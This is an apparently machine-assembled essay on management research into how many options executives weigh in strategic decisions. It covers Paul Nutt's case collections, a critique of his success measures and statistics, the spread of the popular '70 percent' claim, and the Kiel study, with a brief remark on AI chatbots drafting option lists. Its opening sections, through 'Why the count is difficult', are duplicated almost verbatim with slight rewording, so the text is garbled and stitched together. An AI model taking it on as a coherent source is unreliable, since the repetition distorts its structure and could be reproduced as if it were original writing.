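# How many options executives consider in strategic decisions, and what follows when AI writes the options

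## What counts as an option in a strategic decision

A strategic decision commits an organization to something large, such as buying another company, entering a market, building a plant or closing a service. Since the 1970s, management researchers have interviewed executives about how they reached such decisions and have tried to count the courses of action the executives considered before choosing one. The number is often small. How much that matters depends partly on what the researchers counted, and one case shows most of the difficulties of counting.

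During an energy crisis, an outside company offered a manufacturer of air conditioners a licence to sell its proposed solar heat pump, which would use the sun's energy to heat and cool homes. In exchange, the manufacturer would develop a missing part that the design depended on, the heat wheel. The chief executive agreed, and the company spent eight years looking for a material that would both hold moisture and last, but never found one. In all that time the chief executive did not try to redesign the pump without a heat wheel or look for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. The project ended only when energy prices fell and there was no longer a reason for it.

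Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, includes this story among 356 decisions he collected from organizations in the United States and Canada. He writes that once the chief executive had accepted the concept, nobody in the company was prepared to challenge it. Nobody checked or even discussed the expected rise in sales, and subordinates were reluctant to report that the idea did not work. Nutt thinks a different opening question would have helped, such as how to increase sales or how to find a product that complements an air-conditioning business. Either question would have brought in candidates unrelated to heat wheels.

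The case is weaker evidence against considering only one idea than it first appears. Cheap energy would have hurt any other efficient heating product too, and Nutt does not name an alternative that would have done better. But for eight years the company had nothing to compare the heat pump with, and a comparison might have given someone a reason to stop sooner.

### The terms

An option is a course of action that decision-makers could choose. Researchers usually call it an "alternative". The air-conditioning company had one option, which was to take the licence and develop the heat wheel. The status quo is what happens if the organization adopts no new option, which here meant continuing the existing air-conditioning business. When decision-makers can only accept or reject a single proposal, they face a whether-or-not decision.

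The list is the set of options that reaches the person or group who decides. The drafter is whoever writes the list, and may be from outside the organization. In the heat pump case, the list had one option and the drafter was the outside company, which stood to get its missing part developed at someone else's expense.

The word "strategic" is harder to define. Henry Mintzberg and two colleagues gave the best-known definition in a 1976 paper (opening pages reproduced in Value Investing World's *The Structure of “Unstructured” Decision Processes*, 2007). They defined a decision as a specific commitment to action, usually of resources, and a strategic decision as one that is "important, in terms of the actions taken, the resources committed or the precedents set". One objection, which appears in the textbook chapter *Defining Strategic Decisions*, is that importance is subjective unless somebody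 specifies what makes a decision important. In 2018, Michael Leiblein, Jeffrey Reuer and Todd Zenger proposed instead that a decision is strategic to the extent that it depends on other decisions the firm is making at the same time, on what other actors decide, and on decisions at other times.

Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, go further and call it poor practice to label a decision "strategic" just to suggest significance. They would reserve the word for decisions about a new line of business and call other large, costly, precedent-setting decisions "organizational". A solar heat pump might pass their test. Many of the decisions Nutt himself collected would not, since they include equipment purchases, pricing and personnel policy, and middle managers made up about a third of the participants. Most field studies, including his, have still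 used something like Mintzberg's wide sense, so their figures for "strategic decisions" cover many that a board would never see.

Nutt and Wilson write that strategic decisions rarely have one best solution, that they often have a series of possible ones, and that there is no clear end point against which to judge the result. If that is right, a lack of other possible solutions can't explain why a list has only one option.

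### Where options enter

Most accounts of decision making divide it into stages. Herbert Simon set the pattern in 1960 with three stages: intelligence (finding out that something needs deciding), design (working out possible solutions) and choice. Mintzberg and his colleagues elaborated Simon's stages after studying 25 decisions. In *The Conduct of Decision Making*, Nutt (1986) sorted the events in his cases into five stages. The versions correspond roughly as follows.

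| What happens | Simon | Mintzberg and colleagues | Nutt, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices a need | Intelligence | Identification | Formulation |
| Somebody finds or makes options | Design | Development | Concept development, detailing |
| Somebody weighs them and picks | Choice | Selection | Evaluation |
| The organization carries out the choice | | | Installation |

In theory, options enter at the second row, after somebody has worked out what the organization needs. *An empirical taxonomy of IS decision-making processes* (Boonstra, 2004) describes Mintzberg's model, in which an organization may search for a ready-made solution or design its own, and many decisions combine the two by modifying something off the shelf. The heat pump combined them, since the concept was ready-made but the part that would have made it work did not exist yet.

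In practice, organizations often don't follow this order. The air-conditioning company started with an option and never separately set out what it wanted from it. Nutt found this to be the most common way of starting. Managers see a useful-looking idea in the events that prompted them to act, and they turn it into the solution. In his 1986 paper, only one of the five types of process he identified involved any work at the concept stage, where managers could have compared several ideas. In that type, the organization set out to create something new. In the others, the idea came from another organization's practice, from a vendor or from an executive who already favoured it.

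Executives seem to be better at the third row than at the second. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Stop Jumping to Solutions!*, most are very good at deciding when the objectives are clear and the options are specific and defined. When a decision is more complex, they quickly settle on a couple of options and spend most of their time comparing them. This is an informed impression from the writers' own work with senior executives, and it fits Nutt's cases.

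Some researchers doubt that the stages exist except in the minds of the people looking for them. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) argue in *Opening up Decision Making* that organizations often cannot say when or where they made a decision, and that each decision is entangled with others. Mintzberg had helped build the tradition he was criticizing. The stages are still useful as vocabulary, but his objection makes it harder to count what happened in any one of them.

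### Why the count is difficult

When a board decides whether to buy another company, one researcher might count a single option, the purchase, while another might count two, buying and not buying. Published definitions give some support to each count. Boonstra, who studied twenty decisions on information systems, defined his subject as decisions to invest or not to invest, so not investing was a possible outcome in every case but not necessarily an option that anyone listed. CCCOnline's *Understanding Decision-Making*, a textbook chapter, counts inaction among the courses of action a manager may choose.

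Whether researchers count the status quo as an option changes what their results mean. If they always count it, every decision has more than one option, including the heat pump decision. If they leave it out, "more than one option" describes only decisions in which somebody made a second proposal. The least confusing practice is to report the status quo separately and say that the heat pump decision had one option plus the status quo. Even then, it matters whether anybody examined the status quo. If a staff member has worked out what the next five years would look like without firm X, the board can compare that with the purchase. If everyone assumes that "no" is just what happens when the vote fails, the board probably has much less to compare the purchase with.

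Variants cause a different problem, because the number of options depends on how broadly the decision is defined. Over eight years the air-conditioning company must have considered a number of materials for its heat wheel. They are many options for the material but only one option for heating a house. Similarly, if managers invite bids through a request for proposals and five vendors reply, the managers have five options for who supplies the system but perhaps only one for whether to have it. In his 1986 paper, Nutt notes, in an example from accounting, that options for balancing the money a firm owes against the money due to it differ greatly from options that compare such balancing with raising more revenue. He argues that any problem sits inside a larger one and contains smaller ones, so the scope an executive picks largely dictates which solutions can turn up. He suggests producing options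 at several levels of scope, which would at least make the choice of level visible.

Combining options also makes them harder to count. Some of the managers Nutt studied visited several organizations before a major purchase and merged the best features of each into one plan. A researcher would count several options before the managers merged them and one afterward.

Timing also affects which options a researcher can find, because people can raise an idea in a corridor and drop it the same afternoon. According to *Creativity and strategic management*, a paper on top management teams, earlier research had not compared the alternatives a team generated with those it carried out, and had looked only at the ones carried out or at the organization's results. In such research, a team that dropped six ideas before its first formal meeting could look the same as a team that never had them.

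The usual research method does not help much here, because field researchers mostly reconstruct decisions from interviews after the event. Langley and colleagues report a warning by the management scholar Charles Schwenk in 1985 that this may make decisions look tidier than they were. Interviewers may ask questions with a sequence of stages in mind, and interviewees may remember events as more logical than they were. To reduce such errors, Nutt questioned two people separately about each decision, compared their accounts with documents, went back to them over discrepancies, and kept only cases they agreed on and could describe in enough detail. Those steps guard against one person's bad memory, but they are less useful when both people have forgotten an option, and they may favour decisions with a simple story. I expect early options to go missing from such records, which would make lists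 look shorter than they were.

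## What counts as an option in a strategic decision

A strategic decision commits an organization to something large, such as buying another company, entering a market, building a plant or closing a service. Since the 1970s, management researchers have interviewed executives about how they reached such decisions and tried to count the courses of action they considered. The number is often small, but how much that matters depends partly on what the researchers counted. One case shows most of the difficulties in counting options.

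During an energy crisis, an outside company offered a manufacturer of air conditioners a licence to sell a proposed solar heat pump, which would use the sun's energy to heat and cool buildings. In exchange, the manufacturer would develop the heat wheel, a missing part on which the design depended. The chief executive agreed, and for eight years the company looked for a material that would both hold moisture and last, but never found one. In that time the chief executive did not try to redesign the pump without a heat wheel or look for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. The project ended only when energy prices fell and the reason for it disappeared.

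*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) includes this story among 356 decisions that Nutt collected from organizations in the United States and Canada. He writes that once the chief executive had accepted the concept, nobody in the company was prepared to challenge it. Nobody checked or even discussed the expected rise in sales, and subordinates were reluctant to report that the idea did not work. Nutt thinks a different opening question would have helped, such as how to increase sales or how to find a product that complements an air-conditioning business. Either question could have brought in candidates unrelated to heat wheels.

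The case is weaker evidence against considering only one idea than it first appears, because cheap energy would also have hurt any other efficient heating product, and Nutt does not name an alternative that would have done better. But for eight years the company had nothing to compare the heat pump with, and a comparison might have given someone a reason to stop sooner.

### The terms

An option is a course of action that the people deciding could choose. Researchers usually call it an "alternative". The air-conditioning company's only option was to take the licence and develop the heat wheel. The status quo is what happens if the organization adopts no new option, which here meant carrying on with the existing business. In a whether-or-not decision, the people in charge can only accept or reject a single proposal.

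The list is the set of options that reaches the person or group who decides. The drafter is whoever writes the list, and may well be outside the organization. In the heat pump case, the list had one option and the drafter was the outside company, which stood to gain a working heat wheel at someone else's expense.

The word "strategic" is harder to define. Henry Mintzberg and two colleagues gave a much-cited definition in a 1976 paper, and Value Investing World's *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (2007) reproduces its opening. They define a decision as a specific commitment to action, usually of resources, and a strategic decision as one that is "important, in terms of the actions taken, the resources committed or the precedents set". The textbook chapter *Defining Strategic Decisions* includes the objection that importance is subjective unless somebody spells out what it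 consists of. In 2018, Michael Leiblein, Jeffrey Reuer and Todd Zenger proposed distinguishing strategic decisions by their interdependence with other decisions the firm is making at the same time, with other actors' decisions, and with decisions at other times.

Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, consider it poor practice to call a decision "strategic" just to suggest that it is significant. They would reserve the term for decisions about a new line of business and call other large, precedent-setting decisions "organizational". A decision about a solar heat pump might pass their test. Many of the decisions Nutt studied would not, since they include equipment purchases, pricing and personnel policy, and about a third of the participants were middle managers. Many field studies, including his, have used Mintzberg's broader definition, so a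 figure for "strategic decisions" may include many that a board would never see.

Nutt and Wilson write that strategic decisions rarely have one best solution, but often have a series of possible ones and no clear end point against which to judge the result. If that is right, executives who list only one option seldom do so because no other was possible.

### Where options enter

Most accounts of decision making divide it into stages. Herbert Simon set the pattern in 1960 with three: intelligence (finding out that something needs deciding), design (working out possible solutions) and choice. Mintzberg and his colleagues elaborated Simon's stages after studying 25 decisions. Nutt (1986), in *The Conduct of Decision Making*, used five stages to sort the events in his cases. The versions correspond roughly as follows.

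| What happens | Simon, 1960 | Mintzberg and colleagues, 1976 | The five stages of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices a need | Intelligence | Identification | Formulation |
| Somebody finds or makes options | Design | Development | Concept development, detailing |
| Somebody weighs them and picks | Choice | Selection | Evaluation |
| The organization carries out the choice | (outside the model) | (outside the model) | Installation |

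In theory, options enter at the second row, after somebody has worked out what the organization needs. In Mintzberg's model, as Boonstra (2004) describes it in *An empirical taxonomy of IS decision-making processes*, an organization may search for a ready-made solution, design its own, or combine the two by modifying an existing one. The heat pump was a combination, because the concept was ready-made but the part that would have made it work did not exist yet.

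In practice, decisions often don't follow this order. The air-conditioning company started with an option and never set out separately what it wanted. Nutt found that decisions most often start this way, with managers seeing a useful-looking idea in the events that prompted them to act and turning it into the solution. Of the five types of process he identified in his 1986 paper, only one, in which the organization set out to create something new, involved any work at the concept stage. In the others, the idea came from sources such as another organization's practice, a vendor's catalogue or an executive who already favoured it.

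Executives seem to be better at the third row than the second. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Stop Jumping to Solutions!*, most make decisions very well when the objectives are clear and the options are already defined. In more complex situations, they quickly settle on a couple of options and spend most of their time comparing them. This claim is based on the writers' work with senior executives, so it is closer to an informed impression than a count, but it fits Nutt's cases.

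Some researchers doubt that the stages describe much of what really happens. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, argue that many decisions are hard to pin down in time or place, and that each becomes entangled with others. They compare tracing a decision back into an organization to tracing a wave back into the ocean. Mintzberg was criticizing a tradition he had helped to build. The stages are still useful as vocabulary, but the criticism is a problem for anyone who wants to count what happened in one of them.

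### Why the count is difficult

When a board decides whether to buy a firm, one researcher might count a single option, the purchase, while another might count two, buying and not buying. Published definitions allow either count. Boonstra, who studied twenty decisions about information systems, defined them as decisions to invest or not to invest. Not investing was therefore a possible outcome in every case, but not necessarily one that anyone had listed as an option. CCCOnline's textbook chapter *Understanding Decision-Making* counts inaction among the courses of action a manager may choose.

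Whether researchers count the status quo as an option changes what their results mean. If they always count it, every decision has at least two options, so "more than one option" describes all of them, including the heat pump decision. If they leave it out, the phrase describes only decisions in which somebody made a second proposal. The least confusing practice is to report the status quo separately and say that the heat pump decision had one option plus the status quo. It also matters whether anybody examined the status quo. If a member of staff has worked out what the next five years look like without firm X, the board can compare that with the purchase, but it probably has much less to compare if "no" is only what happens when the vote fails.

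Variants cause a different problem, because the number of options depends on how broadly the decision is defined. Over eight years the air-conditioning company presumably tried a number of materials for its heat wheel. They count as many options for building the wheel but only one option for heating a house. Similarly, managers may send out a request for proposals, a document that invites vendors to bid. If five vendors reply, the managers have five options for who supplies the system but perhaps only one for whether to have such a system. Nutt's 1986 paper gives an accounting example, in which options for balancing the money a firm owes against the money due to it differ greatly from options that compare such balancing with raising more revenue. He argues that any problem sits inside a larger one and contains smaller ones, so the scope an executive picks dictates the nature of the solution.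 He suggests generating options at several levels of scope, which would at least make the choice of level visible.

Some of the managers Nutt studied visited several organizations before a major purchase and merged the best features of each into one plan. A researcher would count several options during the search but only one in the final proposal.

People also raise ideas in corridors and drop them the same afternoon. According to *Creativity and strategic management*, a paper on top management teams, earlier research had concentrated on the alternatives that teams realized or on the organization's results, and had not examined how the realized alternatives related to the ones teams generated. In that research, a team that discarded six ideas before its first formal meeting could look the same as one that never had them.

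Field researchers mostly reconstruct decisions from interviews after the event, which does little to settle what counted as an option. Langley and colleagues repeat the management scholar Charles Schwenk's warning that this method may make decisions look tidier than they were. The interviewer may ask questions with a sequence of stages in mind, and the interviewee may remember events as more logical than they were. To reduce such errors, Nutt questioned two people separately about each decision, went back to them over discrepancies, and kept only cases on which they agreed and which they could describe in enough detail. Those steps guard against one person's bad memory, but they help less when both people have forgotten an option, and they may favour decisions with a simple story. The more likely error is that early options are left out, which would make lists look shorter than they were.

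Researchers can also overcount options, because some are listed only for show. Nutt's 1986 paper describes executives who chose site visits or reading material to make their own idea look desirable, and others who ordered an evaluation to collect arguments against expected opponents. The file on such a decision might list three options when the executive considered only one.

### Who writes the list

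Executives supply some options themselves, such as the pet idea Nutt describes, which an executive keeps ready until a problem seems to call for it. More often, others develop the options. In over forty percent of the cases in Nutt's 1986 paper, executives had an expert develop an idea and withheld approval until the expert had shown its value. Business units also write options. When an insurer threatened to cut payments to a hospital, for example, the hospital's chief executive set a savings target and left the department heads to work out the cuts.

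Vendors and consultants have their own interests. Nutt writes in his later paper that vendors often sell a system whether or not it fits the buyer. Architects and auditors cultivate a client until it stops looking elsewhere. Outside consultants need repeat business, so they are slow to criticize what a client says it wants, and Nutt found that they felt less free than staff consultants to depart from the client's established practices. They tended to propose a fix for whatever the client had complained about. Who drafts the list can therefore affect both the number and the kind of options on it.

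An AI system can now be the drafter. A manager can describe a situation to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, ask what the company could do, and get back a list of options. The field studies of executives' options predate such systems by a decade or more, so any conclusion about AI drafters drawn from them is an inference.

A short list of options may be a mistake, as Nutt believes, or a sensible way to save time for busy people with many decisions to make. An executive who chooses only from the list also leaves part of the decision to whoever wrote it. This form of influence is known as agenda control, and it is not obvious whether it grows or shrinks when an AI system writes the list.

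## What Paul Nutt's decision cases show

The usual evidence that executives consider only one option comes from Paul Nutt, who was a professor of management sciences at Ohio State University. For more than two decades he collected decisions from organizations, including the heat pump decision, and recorded how managers made each one and how it turned out. Books, blogs and interviews quote his numbers in several versions, some of which don't match his papers.

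### How Nutt built the collection

Each case started with a top executive, who suggested a current decision and provided documents about it. In most cases the executive had made that decision personally and became the main informant. Nutt then recruited two other people who knew the decision and had to carry it out. He used separate accounts to reconstruct the steps, but relied on the two others for the outcome. They told him whether the organization was using the decision, how long it had taken and how good they thought it was, and he asked them again two years after the first implementation. Decision makers therefore did not rate their own decisions, which removes one obvious source of favorable bias.

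Nutt reduced each case to a one-page summary and sorted the summaries into piles that shared the same steps. He then sorted them again to find the ambiguous ones. A colleague who repeated the sorting agreed with him on 90 percent of the cases. That is good agreement on the sorting, but both worked from summaries Nutt had written.

In his 1986 paper, Nutt estimated that the work took about 20 hours per case, spread over seven years. He had 84 cases usable for one analysis, 73 for the other, and about fifty waiting to be classified. By 1993 the collection had roughly doubled. *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (Nutt, 1993) used 168 cases, and *The Formulation Processes and Tactics Used in Organizational Decision-Making* (Nutt, 1993) used 163. His 1999 article covers 356, and by 2002 the total had passed 400.

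Nutt lists both 1993 papers among the studies behind the 1999 article, so the later figures probably include the earlier cases. If so, a 1999 finding that matches one from 1993 is only partly a replication, because some of the cases are the same.

### The figures of 1999

Nutt classed 223 of the 356 decisions (63 percent) as impositions, in which managers started from a ready-made solution and considered no other. The other 133 were discoveries, in which managers first established what they wanted and then copied, searched for or designed a way to get it.

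Nutt reports two measures of success. Sustained use means the organization kept the decision in use for two years. Full use means it was still using all of the decision after two years. The rates for each way of finding an option were as follows.

| How managers found the option | Cases | Sustained use | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed a ready-made solution | 223 | 55% | 41% |
| Copied one organization's practice | 25 | 59% | 59% |
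| Merged the practices of several organizations | 21 | 71% | 78% |
| Searched among vendors or consultants once | 34 | 63% | 51% |
| Searched repeatedly | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Designed something new | 44 | 63% | 53% |

In the two most successful rows, managers compared several outside sources. One is integrated benchmarking, Nutt's term for merging practices from those sources. In the other, managers searched repeatedly, using a first round of proposals to learn what was on offer. One manager collected several consultants' packages for financial analysis, compared their features, and then sent out a new request for proposals listing features he now knew to exist and to be useful. Managers who search only once write the request with what they know at the start, so they learn and choose at the same time.

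Repeated search succeeded in all nine cases, but nine cases are too few to show how reliable it is. A method that works only three times in four would still succeed in all nine about one time in thirteen. The abstract of Nutt's *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*, published six years earlier, also says that repeated search was quite successful when importance and urgency were low and staff support was good. That gives managers little reason to expect the same success with large, urgent decisions.

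In the row for merged practices, full use (78 percent) exceeds sustained use (71 percent). That should be impossible, because a decision in full use after two years must also have stayed in use for two years. Several percentages also cannot come from the case counts beside them (no whole number of decisions out of 25 gives 59 percent), so Nutt must have calculated some of them from fewer cases. In the text, he writes that organizations fully used 42 percent of ready-made ideas and that only 56 percent "of those" lasted the two years. Taken literally, this means fewer than a quarter of the ideas lasted, but his table gives 56 percent. The definitions given above come from his account of the method and are the more likely reading, but small differences between rows are weak evidence.

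Nutt gives figures on the number of options in a single short passage. He writes that managers used multiple options in less than 20 percent of their decisions, and that success rates rose from 56 percent to 70 percent when they did. An imposition has only one option by definition, so all of the multiple-option decisions must be among the 133 discoveries. At most 71 decisions had multiple options, so at least 62 of the discoveries also ended with one. Managers can therefore set out their aims first, search honestly, and still present only one proposal.

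Nutt gives no group sizes or significance test for the gap of 14 percentage points, but a rough check is possible. Assume the groups were as favourable to him as his words allow, with 71 decisions that had several options and 285 that did not. The standard error of the difference, which is the amount by which chance typically moves a gap like this, is then about 6 points:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 71 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 285) ≈ 0.062

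The gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If the number of options made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. The true gap plausibly lies between about 2 and 26 points. If only a tenth of the decisions had several options, the same gap would be 1.7 standard errors, which most researchers would not accept as a finding. The check also assumes that Nutt made only this comparison, but he compared more than a dozen tactics. The gap is probably real, though it could be small.

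It is also unclear which kind of success the 56 and 70 percent refer to. At most a fifth of decisions were in the better group, so the two rates imply an overall rate below 59 percent. Nutt's totals of 62 percent for sustained use and 50 percent for full use don't match that. But the sustained-use column in the table above, weighted by number of cases, averages about 59 percent, so sustained use is the better guess.

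Nutt found larger differences in what managers did before and after they had a list of options than in the number of options. In 26 cases the manager began by showing colleagues that comparable organizations were doing better, a tactic Nutt calls intervention. One board of directors that felt overloaded compared its duties with those of boards in similar companies and found that it was too involved in daily operations. The chair used the comparison to explain to the people affected why something had to change. Organizations kept 96 percent of such decisions for two years. When managers issued an edict, the figure was 53 percent, and only 35 percent stayed in full use. When managers set an objective first, the rate of sustained use was 70 percent, the same as the success rate for decisions with several options. These rates can't show whether the extra options themselves contributed to success.

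### What success meant

Nutt judged a decision mainly by whether the organization put it to use. He counted a completed merger as a success, and a new information system as a failure if staff carried on with the old one. He chose this test because two informants can agree on whether a decision was used, and because it allows comparison between a hospital and a car-parts maker, which have no profit figure in common.

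But a decision can be put to use without benefiting the organization. Chip and Dan Heath, who did the most to publicize Nutt's work, give an early example in *Decisive* (2013), their popular book warning against decisions with only one option. Quaker Oats announced its purchase of Snapple, a drinks company, in November 1994, and its share price fell 10 percent that day. By March 1997 it was selling Snapple for $300 million, and one assessment estimated that it had overpaid by a billion dollars. Nutt also later described the case as a search that was too narrow. Yet Quaker completed the purchase and ran the business for more than two years, so the decision would count as a success under the 1999 rule.

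Nutt's measure also counts a decision as a failure if a company adopts a system, finds after a year that it does not work, and sensibly drops it. Keeping a mediocre system out of inertia counts as a success.

Some evidence does connect use with value. In an endnote, Nutt reports that use rose with his informants' ratings of a decision's value and fell as decisions took longer. He doesn't say how strong either relationship was. The ratings came from people responsible for carrying out the decision, who might well rate it more highly because they had managed to put it in place.

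Whether a decision stays in use also depends partly on the manager's power. When managers carried out decisions by intervention, all of the top managers' decisions stayed in full use, compared with 75 percent of middle managers'. Nutt's explanation is that a top manager's position helps to guarantee success. Presumably that position also helps bad ideas stay in use.

Nutt gives two reasons why several options help. Managers can combine the best features of each, and they can compare the others with the action they prefer "to demonstrate its merits". The first should produce better decisions. The second should make colleagues more likely to accept a decision, whether or not it is better. A measure of use can't show how much of the gap between one option and several comes from each effect. A manager who adds two weak options to make a favourite look good might raise the chance of adoption,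 which would count as success in Nutt's figures.

The 1999 article's title claim that half of all decisions fail also depends on the measure. It is based on full use, which 50 percent of the decisions achieved. By sustained use, 38 percent failed. Under the full-use measure, a decision counts as a failure even if the manager adopted most of the plan and adapted the rest.

### Which decisions Nutt collected

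Readers who meet Nutt's findings in a book about strategy may picture boards and acquisitions. His table of decision types is more mixed.

| Type of decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Services and products | 94 | 26% |
| Technology, such as equipment | 70 | 20% |
| Internal operations, such as inventory control | 69 | 19% |
| Control systems, such as accounting software | 54 | 15% |
| Reorganizations, such as mergers | 35 | 10% |
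| Personnel policy | 19 | 5% |
| Markets, such as pricing | 15 | 4% |

More than half of Nutt's cases concern equipment, internal operations or control systems. The cases include a hospital's operating room schedule, a bank's decision on whether to drop Saturday service, the disposal of contaminated cattle, and several purchases of medical equipment. Some were large commitments for the organization, but few of the cases resemble a decision to enter a market or buy a competitor.

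The organizations are also less commercial than the article's text suggests. Nutt writes that about half of the decisions came from profit-making companies, but in his table companies account for 35 percent. The largest group, at 41 percent, is private non-profit organizations, a category that includes most American hospitals. He does not explain the difference. Nutt is careless with numbers elsewhere too. For example, he writes that some managers cut the duration of the process "by 300 percent", which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100 percent.

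Nutt responds to concerns about the mixture of cases by saying that results "do not vary much" between types of decision and organization, but the article doesn't include the breakdown. A separate comparison for mergers could not have shown much either way, because fewer than a fifth of the 35 reorganizations might have had several options, leaving perhaps half a dozen cases on one side.

Nutt's cases are most safely described as decisions that managers in medium-sized and large American and Canadian organizations considered worth telling a researcher about. Among these decisions, a single option was normal. Equipment purchases probably attract more options than acquisitions, because rival vendors are easy to invite, and if so the most strategic decisions may have had fewer options than the rest. But a board spending a billion dollars has more reason, and more staff, to look for alternatives,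 and Nutt's data do not settle the question.

### Where the single option came from

Nutt's two papers are more informative about where a lone option came from than about how many options executives considered. For anyone interested in who drafts the options, the origin matters more.

In Nutt's 1999 paper, the most common source of options, in 131 of the 356 decisions, was an idea the manager already had in mind. Managers thought acting on such an idea was decisive, and they hurried even without real time pressure. Many later struggled to show that the idea had the virtues they had claimed, had to coax support from others, and modified the idea repeatedly to make it work. By then money and reputation were at stake, and few wanted to start over. Some had a private interest from the outset. Nutt's 1986 paper describes executives who read trends selectively so that a favourite idea would look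 like the response to an opportunity.

In another 92 decisions, the manager defined a problem and took the solution from the definition. The Ohio Department of Claims, for example, had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. Its director and staff analysed the backlog and decided to pool similar claims and process them in bulk. The backlog kept growing until a claim took a year to process. The director eventually stumbled on the cause, a loophole in the legislation that had accidentally made it easier to qualify for benefits. The legislature closed it after he pointed it out. Because the staff had asked how to process claims faster, they considered only ways of processing claims, which kept the list of options short without anyone needing to impose a favourite idea.

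Copying was the next source. In a fifth of the 1986 cases, managers copied the practice of one prestigious organization almost exactly. They found the practice by visiting a site, reading about it or remembering a previous job, and some hired the person who had installed the system for a competitor. The chief executive of the University of Minnesota's medical centre, for example, went to study how the University of Iowa's centre was governed and carefully noted the functions of its trustees and the prerogatives of its medical staff. But Iowa's centre controlled a great deal of revenue because it had a state-wide monopoly on specialist care for the poor. Minnesota's centre had competitors, so a structure that had developed around a monopoly offered it no guidance.

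The share of such copies fell to 7 percent in 1999, probably more because Nutt had changed his categories than because managers were copying less. By then he counted a case as copying only if managers had set a direction before looking for a model.

Vendors and consultants supplied the rest. In 1986 about 30 percent of decisions involved a search for a ready-made product or service. In some of these searches, managers studied several competing proposals at length. Others were short because the executives thought they already knew how to judge what they were offered, and in two-thirds of the short searches they approached only one supplier. Nutt thinks many of them overrated their ability to recognize a good system. His 1999 article describes organizations that spent heavily on data-processing systems full of features they had no use for, then paid somebody else to write software to make the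 systems fit.

A few executives, about 7 percent in 1986, sensed a need but had no solution in mind. They asked people they trusted for suggestions, and when a workable one came back, they adopted it without testing it because they saw no need to. In most of these cases the executive saw the matter as threatening and ran the search personally, which must have limited the range of suggestions.

Nutt's categories record what the manager did with an option, and often leave open who first thought of it. The heat pump is among the 131 ideas because the chief executive seized on it, although an outside company had proposed it. The published figures don't show how many of the other 130 also came from someone with something to sell. Nutt's work shows clearly that managers often settled on the first option they were given or had thought of, but it shows less about how often an outsider had proposed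 that option.

### From 29 percent to 70 percent

The widely quoted figures come mostly from Nutt's 1993 study of 168 decisions, by way of the Heaths' book. Samuel Thomas Davies' *Decisive Summary* reports that only 29 percent of the teams Nutt studied considered more than one alternative, and that "whether or not" decisions failed 52 percent of the time over the long term, compared with 32 percent for decisions with two or more alternatives.

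The Heath Brothers' endnotes cite table 4, on page 1079 of Nutt's 1993 paper in *Management Science*, for the two failure rates. They give no page for the 29 percent, and it isn't in the paper's abstract. Nutt does write there that managers widely used ready-made ideas and seldom succeeded with them, which is consistent with a low figure. The 29 percent is therefore best quoted as the Heaths' report of Nutt's 1993 study. The phrase "whether or not" also seems to be theirs. For the perils of such decisions, they cite a page of the 1999 article where Nutt writes about managers who fix on a single idea but doesn't use the phrase.

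If the 29 percent is right, about 49 of the 168 decisions had more than one option. The 20-point gap in failure rates is then about 2.5 standard errors, slightly stronger evidence than the later gap. But 29 percent is hard to reconcile with the "less than 20 percent" of 1999. If the 356 decisions include the earlier 168, at most 22 of the 188 new ones, or about 12 percent, had several options. Managers in the newer cases may have considered fewer options, but it seems at least as likely that Nutt changed what he counted as a separate option, since the results depend heavily on that definition. The success rate for decisions with one option also rose between the two reports, from 48 percent to 56, while the rate for several options barely changed.

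The better-known version appeared a month after the book, in the *McKinsey Quarterly* interview *Making great decisions* (Heath and Sibony, 2013). In it, Chip Heath says that the number of alternatives leadership teams consider in "70 percent of all important strategic decisions is exactly one". He credits this to Nutt's career and names no study. The figure most likely comes from subtraction. If 29 percent considered more than one alternative, then 71 percent considered one, which rounds to 70.

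The subtraction is fair if the status quo isn't counted as an option, and Nutt evidently didn't count it. The other changes matter more. A share of 168 collected cases has become a share of all important strategic decisions everywhere. Managers have become leadership teams, though a third of the managers in the larger collection were middle managers. A study with a date and a sample has become the conclusion of a lifetime's work, which sounds weightier and is harder to check. People usually repeat the claim alongside another, that a second option makes a very good decision six times as likely, which comes from an unrelated study of a German company.

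The wording became looser in later retellings. Memex's *How to make better decisions* reproduced the passage from the interview, including the 70 percent figure. *How more options can help make better decisions faster*, a business article, puts the share of leadership teams that consider only one option at 71 percent. A passage on the blog Isegoria applies the 29 percent to "organizational decision makers" and changes the outcome, so that people who considered one alternative "ultimately judged their decision a failure" more than half the time. In the method Nutt described in 1999, the main test was whether the decision was put to use, as reported by people who had not made it. Heath himself extended the claim beyond the people Nutt studied, saying in an interview for Rotman, the business school in Toronto, that the typical person thinks of only one alternative when making a decision.

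*The problem of decision choice* (2019), a post for investors that draws on Steven Johnson's book *Farsighted*, pairs the 29 percent with a claim that decision makers actively sought options beyond those available at the outset in only 15 percent of Nutt's cases. In the 1986 paper, 15 percent is the share of processes that set out to create something new. If the claim comes from that figure, it understates how often managers looked for other options. It leaves out the 30 percent who went to the market for ready-made solutions, some of whom compared several competing proposals at length, and the 6 percent who gathered ideas from several organizations and merged them.

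## The Kiel study and other field counts

The claim that a second option makes a very good decision six times as likely comes from the University of Kiel, where Jürgen Hauschildt wrote a 36-page working paper, *Alternativenzahl und Effizienz von Entscheidungen* ("The number of alternatives and the efficiency of decisions"; Hauschildt, 1982). A journal article followed, *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (Gemunden and Hauschildt, 1985). The titles are so similar that both papers probably draw on the same research. If so, a writer who cites both is citing one study.

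### What the researchers studied

*Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, a set of reading notes by nishio in Japanese with a machine translation, summarizes the data. The data came from a single company with 1,380 employees, whose top managers made 83 decisions over 18 months, each with two, three or four options. Eight years later, the same management team rated how the decisions had turned out. Decisions with three options were rated higher than decisions with two. Decisions with four options were rated lower, but there were only four of these, all about highly complex problems.

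Chip Heath told the story slightly differently in his interview with Olivier Sibony. He described the company as a medium-size technology firm and said its leaders looked back ten years, which is probably eight rounded up.

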